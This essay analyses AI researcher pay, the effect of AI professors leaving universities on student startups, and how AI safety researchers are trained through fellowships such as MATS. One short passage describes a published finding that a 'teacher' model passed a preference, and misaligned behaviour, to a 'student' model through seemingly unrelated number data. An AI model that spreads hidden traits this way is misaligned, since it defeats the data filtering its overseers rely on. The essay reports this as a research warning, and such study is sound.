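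The evidence for individual pay packages is weaker. Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025) collected press reports about Meta's recruits, and Meta declined to comment on their pay. *Million-dollar salaries, billion-dollar stakes* (Mealha, 2026) gives pay terms for Alexandr Wang, the head of Meta's AI effort, that come from an alleged leak. Reuters' *OpenAI, Google, xAI battle for superstar AI talent, shelling out millions* put Google DeepMind's offers to top researchers at $20 million a year.

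| Person | Reported terms from Meta | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Matt Deitke | $250 million over four years, up to $100 million of it in the first | The New York Times reported a deal (Axios) |
| Ruoming Pang | $200 million over several years | Bloomberg reported an agreement (*Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*) |
| Alexandr Wang | $1 million salary, bonuses, and $100–150 million in shares over five years | Alleged leak (Mealha) |
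| Andrew Tulloch | Up to $1.5 billion over at least six years | Meta called the report "inaccurate and ridiculous"; Tulloch had not accepted by August 2025 (Axios) |
| Lucas Beyer and two colleagues | $100 million signing bonus | Beyer called it "fake news" (Axios) |

None of these figures comes from a contract that both sides have made public. The totals also cover several years and often consist mostly of shares, so a recruit could end up receiving a very different amount. Deitke's package would come to $62.5 million a year if spread evenly.

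The largest sums confirmed in sworn testimony are co-founders' stakes in OpenAI. In a 2026 trial, Ilya Sutskever confirmed a stake of $7 billion and Greg Brockman one of nearly $30 billion. These stakes reflect the company's growth rather than what a rival would pay to hire them. Some deals also combine hiring with buying a business. Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in 2024 for Noam Shazeer, key colleagues and the technology of their company, Character.AI (Haranas, 2026, *OpenAI Hires Google Gemini AI Guru*). Shazeer left for OpenAI less than two years later.

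Press coverage of the big moves of 2026 has named researchers more often than it has reported their pay. Axios covered Shazeer's move and that of John Jumper, a Nobel laureate who left Google for Anthropic, but gave no pay figure for either. In China, ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) put top packages at 20 million yuan, or $2.78 million. 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a Chinese article on the contest for AI staff, reported packages of more than 100 million yuan, about $14 million, for a few people at each company. The figures may differ because the two reports define "top" differently.

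Such offers can also raise pay for people who never receive one. Gabaix and Landier's model allows for contagion, in which overpayment by a few firms raises pay at the others. OpenAI's response to recruiters looks like an example. According to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, the company gave staff more shares than competitors did, let new employees own them sooner, and paid retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million. A nonprofit trying to hire one of those employees would have to compete with the higher pay even if Meta had never made that person an offer.

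### Ability, secrets and teams

Perhaps the best-paid researchers are many times better than the rest. Research draws on several skills, such as designing algorithms, writing reliable code and managing thousands of chips, and a weakness in one can make the others less useful. If the effects of these skills multiply, someone who is 1.5 times as good as a colleague at each of five skills will be about 7.6 times as productive. Large differences in output could then come from modest differences in each skill, without any superstar effect.

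This is hard to check because nobody has a good measure of research quality. Epoch AI points to RE-Bench, a set of research tasks from METR, as a serious attempt, but its tasks are small and separate, while a lab's projects involve millions of lines of code, unclear goals and a lot of coordination. Some labs may also misjudge how much quality matters, in which case high pay would reflect their beliefs more than anyone's ability.

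Labs may also be paying for what a person knows. A researcher who has seen the results of a rival's experiments, including the failed ones, can save a new employer the cost of repeating them. According to 华尔街见闻, Chinese companies hire people for their "recipes", meaning their knowledge of how large to make a model, what mix of data to use and which tricks work. A single full experiment can cost tens of millions of yuan. The article credits Zhou Chang, who moved from Alibaba to ByteDance in 2024, with helping ByteDance make a breakthrough in models that handle images and video. It also describes candidates giving away their team's methods during job interviews.

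In the United States, Apple is suing OpenAI, alleging that it used Apple's internal codenames to extract confidential information from job candidates. The allegation is unproven, but the lawsuit suggests that Apple considers the information valuable. If this kind of knowledge raises researchers' pay, that is bad for independent evaluators such as METR, which would be competing to hire people who have it.

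Leadership probably explains some of the largest packages. A manager who makes 50 researchers 10% more productive adds as much as five more researchers would, and may also help attract others. Bosworth described Meta's $100 million offers as being for leadership roles, and Pang had run the team behind Apple's main AI models. Wang had founded a company, and Mealha describes him as valuable for his operational knowledge, not as an academic researcher. Deitke, a 24-year-old hired to do research, is a better example of a superstar in Rosen's sense.

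Deitke's case also shows how much an offer can rise while the researcher's ability stays the same. He turned down $125 million from Meta, which doubled the offer after a meeting with its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, according to a New York Times report relayed by Asianet Newsable. Meta evidently thought Deitke was worth more than its first offer, but the increase doesn't show whether the company was thinking of his ideas or of what another company might do with them.

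### Paying to keep someone from a rival

*Compensating Financial Experts* (Glode and Lowery, 2016) models a labour market in which firms pay workers partly to keep them away from competitors. The firms are banks that trade complicated securities with one another. Skilled people can work as "bankers", who create profitable investments, or as "traders", who help their bank get the better side of a deal. A good trader doesn't increase the banks' combined profits, because whatever one bank gains the other loses.

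Suppose two banks compete for a trader who would win $20 million for one at the other's expense. Each bank gains $20 million if it hires the trader and loses $20 million if the other does, so each will bid up to $40 million. The winner pays $40 million for someone who brings in $20 million and adds nothing to society's wealth. Glode and Lowery call the excess a "defense premium". The salary is a transfer from the bank to the trader, so society loses only what the trader could have produced in a more useful job.

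Bidding of this kind requires a small number of employers and a shortage of qualified people. A bank has no reason to keep a trader from its rivals if none of them would hire the trader, and little reason if there are hundreds of rivals, because it will seldom face the one that would have made the hire. AI comes close to meeting these requirements. A few labs lead the field, and a Chinese headhunter told 华尔街见闻 that only about 200 people in China could lead the pretraining of a large model. Glode and Lowery suggested in a 2012 draft that their reasoning might also apply to patent races, in which a few technology companies compete for the most gifted scientists.

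A better AI model also benefits the people who use it, however, so labs are not just competing over a fixed prize. Suppose a researcher would bring either of two labs $60 million, of which $40 million would come from the other lab's customers and $20 million from new business. Hiring the researcher is worth $60 million, and losing them to the rival costs $40 million, so each lab will bid up to $100 million. The industry as a whole earns only $20 million more. The bid therefore exceeds the social value of the hire unless users gain at least $80 million beyond what they pay. They might gain that much if the improvement is useful enough, but any increase in the risk of serious harm would have to be subtracted from the social value.

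Epoch AI also thinks competition could push pay above the social value of the work. Labs may believe they are racing for a prize worth tens of trillions of dollars a year, and a slightly better chance of winning it would justify almost any salary. Epoch AI compares them to high-frequency traders, who spend huge sums to trade slightly faster. Research on finance gives some reason to doubt that the superstar effect alone explains such high pay. Glode and Lowery cite Philippon and Reshef's finding that matching talent to large firms could explain only a small fraction of financial executives' high pay.

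### Does the effect extend to safety work?

Both of Rosen's conditions could hold for safety work itself. A safety technique can reach as large a market as any other improvement to a model. A better method for detecting deception would work on every copy of the model, and on other companies' models too if the lab published it. Safety experiments also use scarce computing power, so choosing them well matters.

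How much a lab will pay for a safety researcher depends on how much of the benefit the lab itself receives. If a better researcher would create $100 million of benefit, but $90 million of it would go to the public and other companies, the lab has reason to pay a premium of at most $10 million. Labs also have little reason to keep safety researchers from rivals. A lab may even gain when a competitor's models become safer, since one company's accident could bring new rules for all of them.

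The bankers in Glode and Lowery's model are in a similar position. *Compensating Financial Experts*, Glode's (2015) summary of the research, explains that part of the value bankers create goes to other firms when their own firm sells the investment. Hiring bankers is therefore like providing a public good, and they earn less than equally skilled traders. The parallel suggests that a market led by labs would underpay people for safety work compared with product work.

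The 2012 draft also contains a reason to expect the opposite inside a lab. If a firm can easily move workers between tasks, it has to pay all of them what traders earn, because any of them could become a trader at a rival. Since safety and product work require similar skills, many technical safety researchers' pay would follow the pay for product work, however much the lab values their safety research. Researchers whose skills have less commercial use, such as theorists, would benefit less. These are inferences from a model of banks, and the salaries of labs' safety staff would be a better test.

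Employers outside the labs have to match that pay without the commercial return that supports it. In Gabaix and Landier's model, competition sends the best people to the places where they add the most value, but only because each firm's bid reflects everything a person would add. An independent evaluator's checks on AI models might be worth $20 billion to the public. A researcher who improved them by 1% would add $200 million, twice as much as on the lab's $10 billion project. Yet an evaluator with an annual budget of $30 million could not come near the lab's bid. The researcher would end up at the lab, where they would add less value, even though they and both employers had acted sensibly.

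If the superstar effect explains the pay gap, the best-paid researchers may be only slightly better than the next group, and an outside employer such as an evaluator could hire from that group and lose little quality. If the best-paid researchers are ten times better, or if their value comes from knowing a lab's methods, there may be no cheaper substitute.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

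Investors have money at stake when a researcher leaves, so share prices may offer evidence of a researcher's value, though other news also moves them. On 22 June 2026, after Shazeer and Jumper announced their departures, shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, closed down about 5%. IBTimes UK's *Google Loses Top AI Talent to Rivals* put the loss at $264 billion, more than a thousand times Deitke's reported package. But Quartz (2026) linked the fall partly to an interview in which Microsoft's chief executive described AI as increasingly a commodity. Morningstar's analyst note *Alphabet* left its estimate of the company's fair value unchanged.

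Alphabet's shares fell again in August, by as much as 5.4%, on reports that Jeff Dean and three other veterans were leaving to found a company, according to *Alphabet shares fall 5% as AI pioneer Jeff Dean exits* (2026). If investors cared mainly about departures strengthening competitors, one would expect a smaller fall than in June, because Dean's group was not joining a rival lab. But two days of noisy share prices are too little evidence to test this explanation, and the new company could become a competitor itself. A better test would examine many departures and separate people who joined rivals from people who left the industry.

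Detailed pay records would be better evidence still. If project size drives pay, researchers of similar ability should earn more when labs' projects grow, and pay should fall when investment does. If labs pay for secrets, the premium should shrink the longer a researcher has been away from a leading lab, and drop when someone publishes the method that researcher knows. If labs pay for leadership, most of the premium should disappear among people who lead teams of the same size.

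Measuring real differences in ability requires an experiment. A lab could give several researchers the same computing power and the same open problem, then have judges compare the results without knowing who produced them. Repeating this with pairs of less expensive researchers would directly test Rosen's second condition, including whether the two researchers in a pair come up with the same ideas, as Epoch AI's example assumes.

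If a lab bids for researchers to keep them from rivals, we would expect it to pay more for someone a competitor is about to hire than for an equally good researcher whose alternative is a university or a nonprofit. We would also expect it to sometimes hire people and then give them little important work. Labs already know whether they do these things, because their recruiters record competing offers, but they have obvious reasons not to publish this information.

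## What students lose when AI professors leave

A company that hires an AI professor pays for the professor's work but not for the teaching and advice that students at the old university lose. Gofman and Jin (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, found that after a university lost tenured AI professors, its graduates founded fewer AI startups, and those startups raised less money.

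Startup formation does not measure learning or social value. A graduate who understands AI well may prefer a job at Google to founding a company, and a startup can attract investors without doing much good for anyone else. Gofman and Jin say they did not study the wider effects on welfare. Startups are easier to study because public databases record their founders and funding, while nobody keeps comparable records of what each class of students learned.

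The article appeared in the *Journal of Finance*, but the detailed figures below come from Gofman and Jin's July 2022 draft. The draft has almost the same abstract, although some estimates may have changed before publication.

### Counting professors and founders

Gofman and Jin searched LinkedIn for AI professors, using job titles and the names of 7,650 reviewers and committee members from three large AI conferences. They narrowed the results to 4,086 people who had held tenured or tenure-track posts, then looked for anyone who had moved to a company or taken a second job at one. They counted 211 such departures from North American universities between 2004 and 2018. Of these professors, 149 joined firms and 62 founded startups. Seventy of the 211 kept a university post.

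About two-thirds of these professors had tenure, so they were more senior as a group than the leavers Akcigit and colleagues tracked in Census records. Google and DeepMind together hired 22 of them, more than any other company, and Carnegie Mellon lost 16, more than any other university. Only one professor left in 2004, compared with 40 in 2018. On average, the 2018 leavers accounted for 19% of all citations to AI professors at their universities, up from around 5% for those who left between 2005 and 2011.

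Gofman and Jin's search found, on average, 71% of the AI professors listed on four universities' websites. But those websites list current staff, so this check can't show how many complete departures the search missed. Missing departures make the comparison between universities less accurate, which tends to make estimated effects too small. They also make departure rates look too low, which could make the effect of each departure look too large.

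Gofman and Jin used Crunchbase, a database of startups, to identify 504 students who graduated from 84 universities between 2010 and 2018 and then founded AI startups, 432 in all. For comparison, they also identified 1,531 founders of other information technology (IT) startups. Among the AI founders, 26% had a PhD, compared with 9% of the other IT founders.

### From one departure to an estimate

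Gofman and Jin measured brain drain as the share of a university's AI professors who left each year, averaged over several years before a class graduated. The average university in the study had seven AI professors. If one of the seven left in 2010 and nobody else left between 2009 and 2014, the departure rate would be 14.3% for 2010 and zero for the other years. For the class of 2015, the average would be 4.8% over 2009–2011, four to six years before graduation, and 2.4% over 2009–2014, the full six years before graduation.

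They then estimated this equation for each university and graduation year:

ln(1 + founders) = β × departure rate + φ × department rank + university effect + year effect + error

"Founders" is how many people in that graduating class later started an AI company, and β shows how that number changes with the departure rate. The university effect removes anything that stays the same at one university, such as Stanford's closeness to investors. The year effect removes anything that affects every university at once. For example, 2018 graduates had less time to found a company than 2010 graduates. With these effects removed, β shows whether a university's graduates founded fewer companies than usual, relative to graduates elsewhere in the same year, after the university had lost more professors than usual. The regression also controls for department rank, in case the whole department was getting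 better or worse.

A similar equation models the money each startup raised in its early rounds, up to and including series A, which is usually the first large investment. It includes effects for the founder's university and the startup's city and founding year, and adjusts for features such as the founder's degree.

### Fewer founders and less money

The table gives the estimates of β, with standard errors in brackets. An estimate about twice as large as its standard error is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

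| Departures | AI founders | Other IT founders | AI startup funding | Other IT startup funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenured, 4–6 years before graduation | −3.90 (1.07) | −3.00 (2.39) | −18.92 (5.82) | 0.23 (4.84) |
| Tenured, 1–3 years before | −0.82 (0.58) | −0.14 (1.25) | −7.90 (3.60) | 5.02 (3.39) |
| Untenured, 4–6 years before | 0.16 (1.85) | 1.23 (1.65) | 13.80 (20.66) | −9.87 (6.50) |
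| Untenured, 1–3 years before | −2.81 (2.19) | −4.15 (2.80) | 24.45 (20.43) | 1.75 (13.91) |

Gofman and Jin report their main results for an increase of one standard deviation in the departure rate, a measure of how much the rate typically varies. For tenured professors who left four to six years before students graduated, one standard deviation is 1.2 percentage points. An increase of that size goes with nearly 5% fewer AI founders and 20% less early funding, or $1.66 million less for the average AI startup.

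A 5% fall in founders is a very small number of people, because the average university produced only 0.667 AI founders a year and at least half of all graduating classes produced none. Five per cent of 0.667 is 0.033, or one founder every 30 years. The true figure is probably somewhat larger, because the estimate applies to one plus the number of founders. A fall of nearly 5% from 1.667 is about 0.076 founders a year, which is 11% of the average, or one founder every 13 years.

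A standard deviation is also an awkward unit here. A single departure raises the three-year average by 1.2 percentage points only if the university has 28 AI professors. At a university with seven, it raises the average by four times as much. For the three graduating classes affected, the estimate implies 0.38 founders a year instead of 0.67, or roughly 0.85 fewer founders in total (95% range: 0.4 to 1.2). If this effect is real, it is large for one departure, since a university that would have produced two AI founders in three years would produce just over one.

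The estimated drop in funding is also uncertain, with a 95% range of 9% to 31%. It comes from only 238 pairs of founders and startups, and the equation uses much of that information to estimate separate effects for universities, cities and years. According to the draft's introduction, departures one to three years before graduation had no significant effect on funding, but its results show a significant fall of about 17–19%.

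The conclusion that only tenured departures matter is also weaker than it looks, because the estimates for untenured professors are too imprecise to rule out either large effects or none.

The last class studied graduated in 2018, so the founder estimates for departures four to six years before graduation cover only professors who left by 2014. The main result therefore excludes the peak years of 2017 and 2018.

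### The trouble with adding one

Zero has no logarithm, so Gofman and Jin added one to every count of founders before taking logs. Many economists do this, but it distorts percentages when counts are small. If a university goes from one founder to none, the count falls by 100%, but the count plus one falls by only 50%. If it goes from eleven founders to ten, the two figures are 9% and 8%.

Cohn, Liu and Wardlaw (2022) showed in *Count (and Count-Like) Data in Finance* that estimates made this way have no natural interpretation and can have the wrong sign. They recommend Poisson regression, which models the expected count directly and can handle zeros. When they applied both methods to data from six published finance papers, the two methods gave main estimates with opposite signs in three of them.

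The size of such an estimate also depends on the units. Chen and Roth (2022) proved in *Logs with zeros?* that if a cause changes the chance of a zero, a researcher can obtain an effect of any size by rescaling the outcome, for example by switching from dollars to cents. Gofman and Jin tried replacing the logarithm with the inverse hyperbolic sine, a similar function that accepts zeros. With the same data, their main estimate went from −3.90 to −5.03, which is 29% larger in magnitude. Both estimates are negative and significant, but this is limited reassurance because Chen and Roth's criticism applies to both. A Poisson regression would be a better check, but the draft does not include one.

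Other checks are more encouraging. Restricting the sample to universities with more AI professors gave estimates between −3.6 and −5.4. The first draft, which covered 363 founders and 177 startups according to *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), also found a negative effect, so the result held when much more data was added. The funding estimates avoid the problem of zeros because every startup in that analysis had raised some money.

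### What might explain the fall

Gofman and Jin think the most likely explanation is that students learned less about AI. It was not obvious in advance that this would matter. The economist Edward Lazear had argued that entrepreneurs need a balance of skills more than deep expertise in one, and a founder who knows little about AI can hire people who know a lot. Free software and online courses could also make up for a missing professor.

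The best evidence for lost knowledge is that some professors' departures seemed to matter much more than others'. The estimated effect was −9.07 for professors who worked on deep learning, the method behind most recent progress in AI, compared with −1.46 for other AI professors. General skills such as leadership would not explain this gap, since there is no reason to think deep-learning professors taught them better. The effect of tenured departures also came almost entirely from universities with top-10 computer science departments, where professors were more likely to be working on the newest methods. But only about 90 of the 504 founders came from those departments, and companies may also have recruited there more heavily.

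Gofman and Jin also argue that advanced students lost the most, as one would expect if specialised knowledge mattered, but the evidence for this is weak. The AI Index (2021), summarising an earlier draft, reported that PhD students were the most affected. In the 2022 draft, the estimates for deep-learning departures are −2.5 for founders with only a bachelor's degree, −6.0 for those with a master's and −5.8 for those with a PhD. Gofman and Jin point out that the bachelor's figure is significantly smaller than the −9.1 for all graduates. But adding one to the counts shrinks the estimate for any small group. Founders with only a bachelor's degree make up 26% of the total, so their estimate would be about −3.3 even if every group had the same percentage loss. A fairer comparison is with founders who have a PhD, who are equally numerous, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

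AI startups whose founders had more education raised more money. In series A rounds, founders with a bachelor's degree raised an average of $9.3 million, those with a PhD raised $16.1 million, and professors raised $19.8 million. Investors seem to value expertise, or at least the credentials that go with it.

Another possibility is that talented students chose other universities after the departures. To test this, Gofman and Jin counted winners of 11 prestigious fellowships among new PhD students in AI. They identified 424 winners and found no sign that universities attracted fewer of them after losing professors. This is useful evidence about the strongest PhD students, but not about the 60% of founders whose highest degree was a bachelor's or a non-MBA master's.

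Students may also have lost introductions to investors. Professors are more likely to know investors nearby, so Gofman and Jin expected the loss to hurt founders who stayed in their university's city more than founders who moved away. For departures over the full six years before graduation, they found a clear effect only on founders who moved. But for departures of tenured professors four to six years before graduation, the estimates were −2.1 for founders who stayed and −2.8 for those who moved. In numbers of people, those who stayed make up roughly a third of the missing founders, even though only 13% of founders stayed. Lost contacts may therefore have played a larger part than Gofman and Jin concluded.

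A professor who joins a company might hire former students who would otherwise have founded startups. If this were the main cause, the most recent departures should have had the largest effect, but they did not. Gofman and Jin also found no significant link between how much money professors' own startups raised and how many students became founders. That test leaves out the 149 professors who joined firms, many of which were large companies with plenty of jobs to offer.

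Companies may also have become more interested in a particular university, hiring first its professors and later its graduates. Gofman and Jin think this is unlikely because recruiters would not need four to six years to notice a source of talent, especially at a famous department. The argument is reasonable, but they had no data on where graduates worked. The share of new AI PhDs who took company jobs rose steeply over the same period, and a graduate who takes a well-paid job instead of starting a company has not necessarily learned less.

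### The comparison with other startups

If a university's finances or its city's economy got worse, professors might leave and fewer graduates might start companies, even if the departures had no effect on the graduates. Gofman and Jin checked for this by looking at other IT startups, because a general decline should reduce those too.

The funding comparison strongly supports an effect specific to AI. Tenured departures four to six years before graduation were associated with much less funding for AI startups and no change for other IT startups. The comparison of founders is less clear. The estimate for other IT founders is −3.00, not far from the −3.90 for AI founders, but it is so imprecise that the true value could be zero or larger than the AI effect. Because other IT founders are three times as common, −3.00 is a smaller percentage loss, a little under half the AI figure, but it does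 not show that other founders were unaffected.

Even a perfect comparison between AI founders and other IT founders would not account for a decline confined to AI. Suppose a university stops investing in AI while the rest of its computer science department does well. Its AI professors leave, its AI courses get worse, and a few years later it produces fewer AI founders but as many other IT founders as before. Part of that drop would have happened even if the professors had stayed, because the university had stopped investing in AI.

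### Why earlier departures seem to matter more

A student who arrives after a professor has left learns nothing from that professor, while one already enrolled may have taken a course or received advice. Gofman and Jin therefore see the stronger effect of departures before a student arrives as evidence of lost knowledge. Chance would rarely produce so large a difference between these and later departures in the number of founders, but the difference in funding is less certain.

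But professors who left four to six years before students graduated did not always leave before those students enrolled. An undergraduate degree usually takes four years, so most of those departures happened before undergraduates arrived. A PhD often takes five years or more, so some of the PhD students had probably already started and may have lost a supervisor. Master's students stay for one or two years, so a professor who left three years before they graduated had also left before they enrolled. The timing fits the argument best for undergraduates, the group for whom Gofman and Jin found no clear effect.

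They tried to address part of this problem by removing master's graduates from the funding analysis. The estimate for tenured departures one to three years before graduation was then no longer significant, which they took as support for their explanation. But the estimate had grown in magnitude, from −7.9 to −11.1, and lost significance because the sample shrank from 238 to 138. Using each founder's actual enrolment date would be a better test.

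### Part-time professors and their replacements

Gofman (2021) reported in *The AI brain drain* that student entrepreneurship suffered more when professors kept a part-time university post than when they left completely, although Fortune notes that part-time professors can go on training graduate students.

Gofman suggested that part-time professors are distracted from their students, and that a university can't hire a full-time replacement while they keep their posts. Gofman also noted that the most prominent professors are the most likely to stay on part-time, which makes the finding harder to interpret. Losing half of a famous professor's time may hurt students more than losing all of someone else's, but those students could still be better off than if the famous professor had left completely.

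The finding is tentative. Gofman gave no figures for it in the 2021 blog post, and the July 2022 draft does not compare part-time and complete departures. With only 70 part-time cases over 15 years, any estimate would be imprecise.

Gofman also reported that when professors left completely, there was no measurable effect on startups if the university hired a replacement with similar credentials. The harm was greater when the replacement was untenured or came from a lower-ranked university. If this is right, universities can avoid much of the damage, but only if they can afford to compete for replacements.

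### When professors had no choice

*Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) studies professors who were forced to leave, and it measures outcomes closer to what students learn. In April 1933, the Nazi government passed a law to expel Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which included most university professors. By the end of 1934, German universities had lost 41 of their 224 mathematics professors, or 18%. These 41 had produced almost half of the group's research, measured by citations. Göttingen lost ten of its 17 mathematicians, while many departments lost none.

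Waldinger followed all 690 people who earned a mathematics PhD at a German university between 1923 and 1938. Waldinger measured each department's faculty quality as the average of its professors' citation scores from before the dismissals. This average fell if the government dismissed the department's best professor and rose if it dismissed the weakest. Waldinger used only the changes caused by the dismissals to estimate how faculty quality affected students. The dismissals did not depend on how well a department's students were doing, so this method avoids the main weakness of Gofman and Jin's study.

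The effects were large. The table shows what a rise of one standard deviation in faculty quality did for a PhD student.

| Outcome | Average student | Effect of better faculty |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | 13 percentage points more |
| Became a full professor | 19% | 10 percentage points more |
| Had work that others cited | 30% | 16 percentage points more |
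| Lifetime citations | 11.2 | 6.3 more |

A fall in quality would have the opposite effect. According to Times Higher Education, careers suffered most among students whose supervisors had been highly cited. Publications and professorships depend partly on reputation and contacts, so they are also imperfect measures of learning, but they reflect research ability much more directly than startups do.

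The dismissals were a far greater shock than most AI departments have experienced, and they happened under a dictatorship that harmed students in other ways. Waldinger accounts for this harm by comparing departments that were all subject to the same national policies, and the results hold without Jewish students, whom the regime persecuted directly. Most of the posts took years to fill, partly because the German states did not want to pay a new professor while still paying a dismissed one's pension. A university that loses an AI professor completely can start looking for a successor at once, although it may struggle to match what companies pay.

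Students also had little chance to keep working with the professors they had lost, because most of the dismissed mathematicians soon left Germany and those who stayed could no longer use university resources. An AI professor who joins a company in the same city can still meet students, read their drafts and help them find internships. Such contact may be one reason Gofman and Jin found little effect on the number of founders when professors left in the three years before graduation.

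## Whether the findings about professors apply to safety researchers

The students in Waldinger's study wanted to become mathematicians, and those in Gofman and Jin's went on to found companies. Nobody seems to have run a similar study of people training for AI safety, so the claim that labs are using up the supply of future safety researchers rests on reasoning rather than direct evidence. The argument is that safety research depends on a small number of expert teachers, who stop teaching when they join a lab, and that labs do not replace the teaching that is lost. Hiring by labs today would therefore mean fewer independent safety researchers, those working outside the labs, in later years.

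The claim that labs do not replace the teaching is the most doubtful step, because lab employees already train many newcomers to the field.

### How people learn safety research

A doctoral student spends about five years in one professor's group and learns to choose research problems as well as solve them. Many safety researchers have skipped this stage. In a 2024 alumni survey by MATS, a nonprofit research fellowship in Berkeley and London, only 20% of respondents had a PhD, and 40% had no degree higher than a bachelor's.

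MATS gives each fellow a mentor and 12 weeks for a project, with an optional extension of 6 to 12 months. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 programme. According to MATS (2026), a language model screened and scored the applications, about 600 people reached the final stage, and mentors ranked the applicants who had chosen them. Around 120 received offers. For the autumn programme, MATS (2026) advertised a stipend of $5,000 a month, free housing and $8,000 a month for computing.

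*AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists several alternatives. At LASR Labs in London, small teams take a project from idea to publication in 13 weeks. The Astra Fellowship in Berkeley lasts five months and does not require previous safety experience.

Labs run fellowships too. Larkin relays an estimate that the Anthropic Fellows Program accepts about 1.6% of more than 2,000 applicants, which would be just over 30 people. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* places OpenAI's Safety Fellowship in the same top tier as MATS. In November 2026, Anthropic (2026) invited professors, company founders and senior engineers to apply for a Residency of six weeks to six months. It pays at a rate of $350,000 to $500,000 a year and does not require a background in machine learning.

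### What a departing expert takes away

There is fairly good evidence that university teaching suffers when experts leave. Waldinger found that students did worse after mathematicians were dismissed, and Gofman and Jin's results for AI professors are consistent with this. But many of the safety researchers whom labs hire were never professors. An evaluator who leaves METR for OpenAI may have taught colleagues a lot by working alongside them, but nobody has measured how much those colleagues lose when the evaluator leaves.

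Safety research may lose nothing even when a professor leaves a university. If a physics professor joins Anthropic's Residency and stays in AI safety, safety research gains someone who may later train others, and the students who lose a teacher are in physics. The argument about losing teachers applies best to professors who already supervise students in AI safety, and they are a small part of the 12,000 academic AI researchers in the Census study.

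### How few mentors there are

MATS had about 100 mentors for its 120 fellows in summer 2026, so most mentors can have taken only one or two fellows. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts about 600 full-time equivalents in technical safety research, so the mentors in this one programme are equal in number to about a sixth of the technical field. People who run safety organisations also complain that they have more promising juniors than senior people to supervise them.

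Low acceptance rates are weaker evidence of a shortage of mentors. MATS rejects about 95% of applicants, but some applicants are not ready, and MATS has to pay for each fellow's housing and computing as well as find a mentor.

A programme with 100 mentors can also survive losing one. It would have about one place fewer, and a former fellow might be able to step in. The loss would be more serious if a few mentors mattered far more than the rest, as a few of the mathematicians did in Waldinger's study, or if a subject had only one or two mentors. Fellows' topics tend to cluster. According to MATS, 52% of fellows' presentations at the end of the winter 2023–24 programme were about interpretability. Losing one interpretability mentor would probably do little harm, but a neglected subject could lose half its teaching if one mentor left.

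### Where the trainees go

Most people who finish these programmes seem to stay in AI safety, but it is much harder to tell whether they work for a lab or for an organisation that checks labs.

In 2024, MATS published results from alumni of its first four programmes, and it followed these with a larger survey in the third quarter of 2025. Chris Clay's *Where do AI safety fellows go* examines the profiles of 647 current and former fellows from nine programmes, including MATS.

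| Source | People | Coverage | Where they were |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, 2024 | 72 | 46% response rate | 49% working or interning on alignment or control; 29% doing alignment research independently; 1.4% working on capabilities |
| MATS, 2025 | 123, of whom 106 in the analysis | MATS gives no response rate | 50% to over 80% at a safety nonprofit or company, depending on the cohort |
| Clay | 647 | A third to a half of all alumni, by Clay's estimate | About 80% in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits |

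("Control" means limiting the harm an AI system could do even if it were trying to cause some. The 1.4% working on capabilities is one person.)

The 2025 survey is the most recent, but it can't settle the question. Averaged over all cohorts, its figures put 95% of respondents at an AI safety organisation and 81% at a frontier lab, so at least three-quarters must be in both groups. These figures are hard to reconcile with the 50–80% in MATS's own summary. MATS had trained about 450 people by then, so if it contacted all of them, only about 27% replied. MATS also warns that the respondents were mostly its more engaged and successful alumni.

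Clay's figures suggest that over 40% of fellows went to nonprofits. This is less reassuring for independent employers than it seems, because only a third of the profiles came from MATS, and several of the other programmes prepare people for policy work, which labs need less of. Clay classified jobs using AI tools and quick personal judgements, and describes the results as directional. The figures also leave out anyone who doesn't mention the fellowship on LinkedIn. A commenter pointed out that Clay found only 218 of MATS's 446 alumni, and suspected that many of the others had left the field.

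MATS reported that 80% of people who finished the program before 2025 work on AI safety or security, with more than 200 at employers including Anthropic, OpenAI, the UK's AISI and METR. That figure, too, counts people who help Anthropic test its models together with people who check those tests from outside.

Estimates of the whole field don't provide the missing data. The 2025 analysis estimated a total of about 1,100 full-time equivalents but didn't reliably divide them between labs, nonprofits, governments and universities. In a comment on *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, its author suspected that safety work had grown faster in universities than at newer nonprofits, and that the true total could be much higher. If so, the count leaves out many of the professors and students that the argument about lost teaching concerns.

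### Labs as teachers

A researcher who joins a lab can still train outsiders. MATS lists mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, as well as from METR and AISI. A professor who moved to a lab could keep mentoring through MATS, though their students would change every few months.

Lab fellowships have also produced research that anyone can use. In one project, Anthropic fellows found that a model can pass on a preference through seemingly unrelated data. They had a "teacher" model that preferred owls generate sequences of numbers, then trained a "student" model on the numbers. The student came to prefer owls too. Misaligned behaviour spread in the same way, even through carefully filtered data, but only if both models started from the same base model. Anthropic published the finding, which is a useful warning for any company that trains new models on the output of old ones.

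But labs decide how much of this teaching to offer and what it covers. Anthropic's Residents work on problems set by Anthropic's researchers. Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* describes fellowship projects as bets on where to train the next researchers. A lab has little reason to train researchers in a subject that could embarrass it, such as whether its published safety claims are true. Lab mentors may also draw students towards their employers, and Larkin notes that MATS often leads to jobs at labs.

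Whether a short programme can replace a doctorate is a separate question. A 12-week fellowship is less than 5% as long as a five-year PhD, and the longest extension brings it to about a quarter. Still, 68% of alumni in the 2024 survey had published work on alignment, most commonly as a post on the online forum LessWrong. Of the 106 people in the 2025 analysis, 64% had published something since MATS and a third had a paper at a leading conference.

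It is hard to know how much of this MATS caused. In 2024, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. But people are poor judges of what they would have done otherwise, and MATS selects the most promising applicants from a very large pool. In 2025, 32 respondents credited MATS with improving their research skills and 30 with strengthening their CV. Someone who mainly needed the credential might have become just as good a researcher without the fellowship.

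A short programme is probably enough training for a first job in safety, but I expect it to be a worse substitute for longer training if someone will later run an independent research group.

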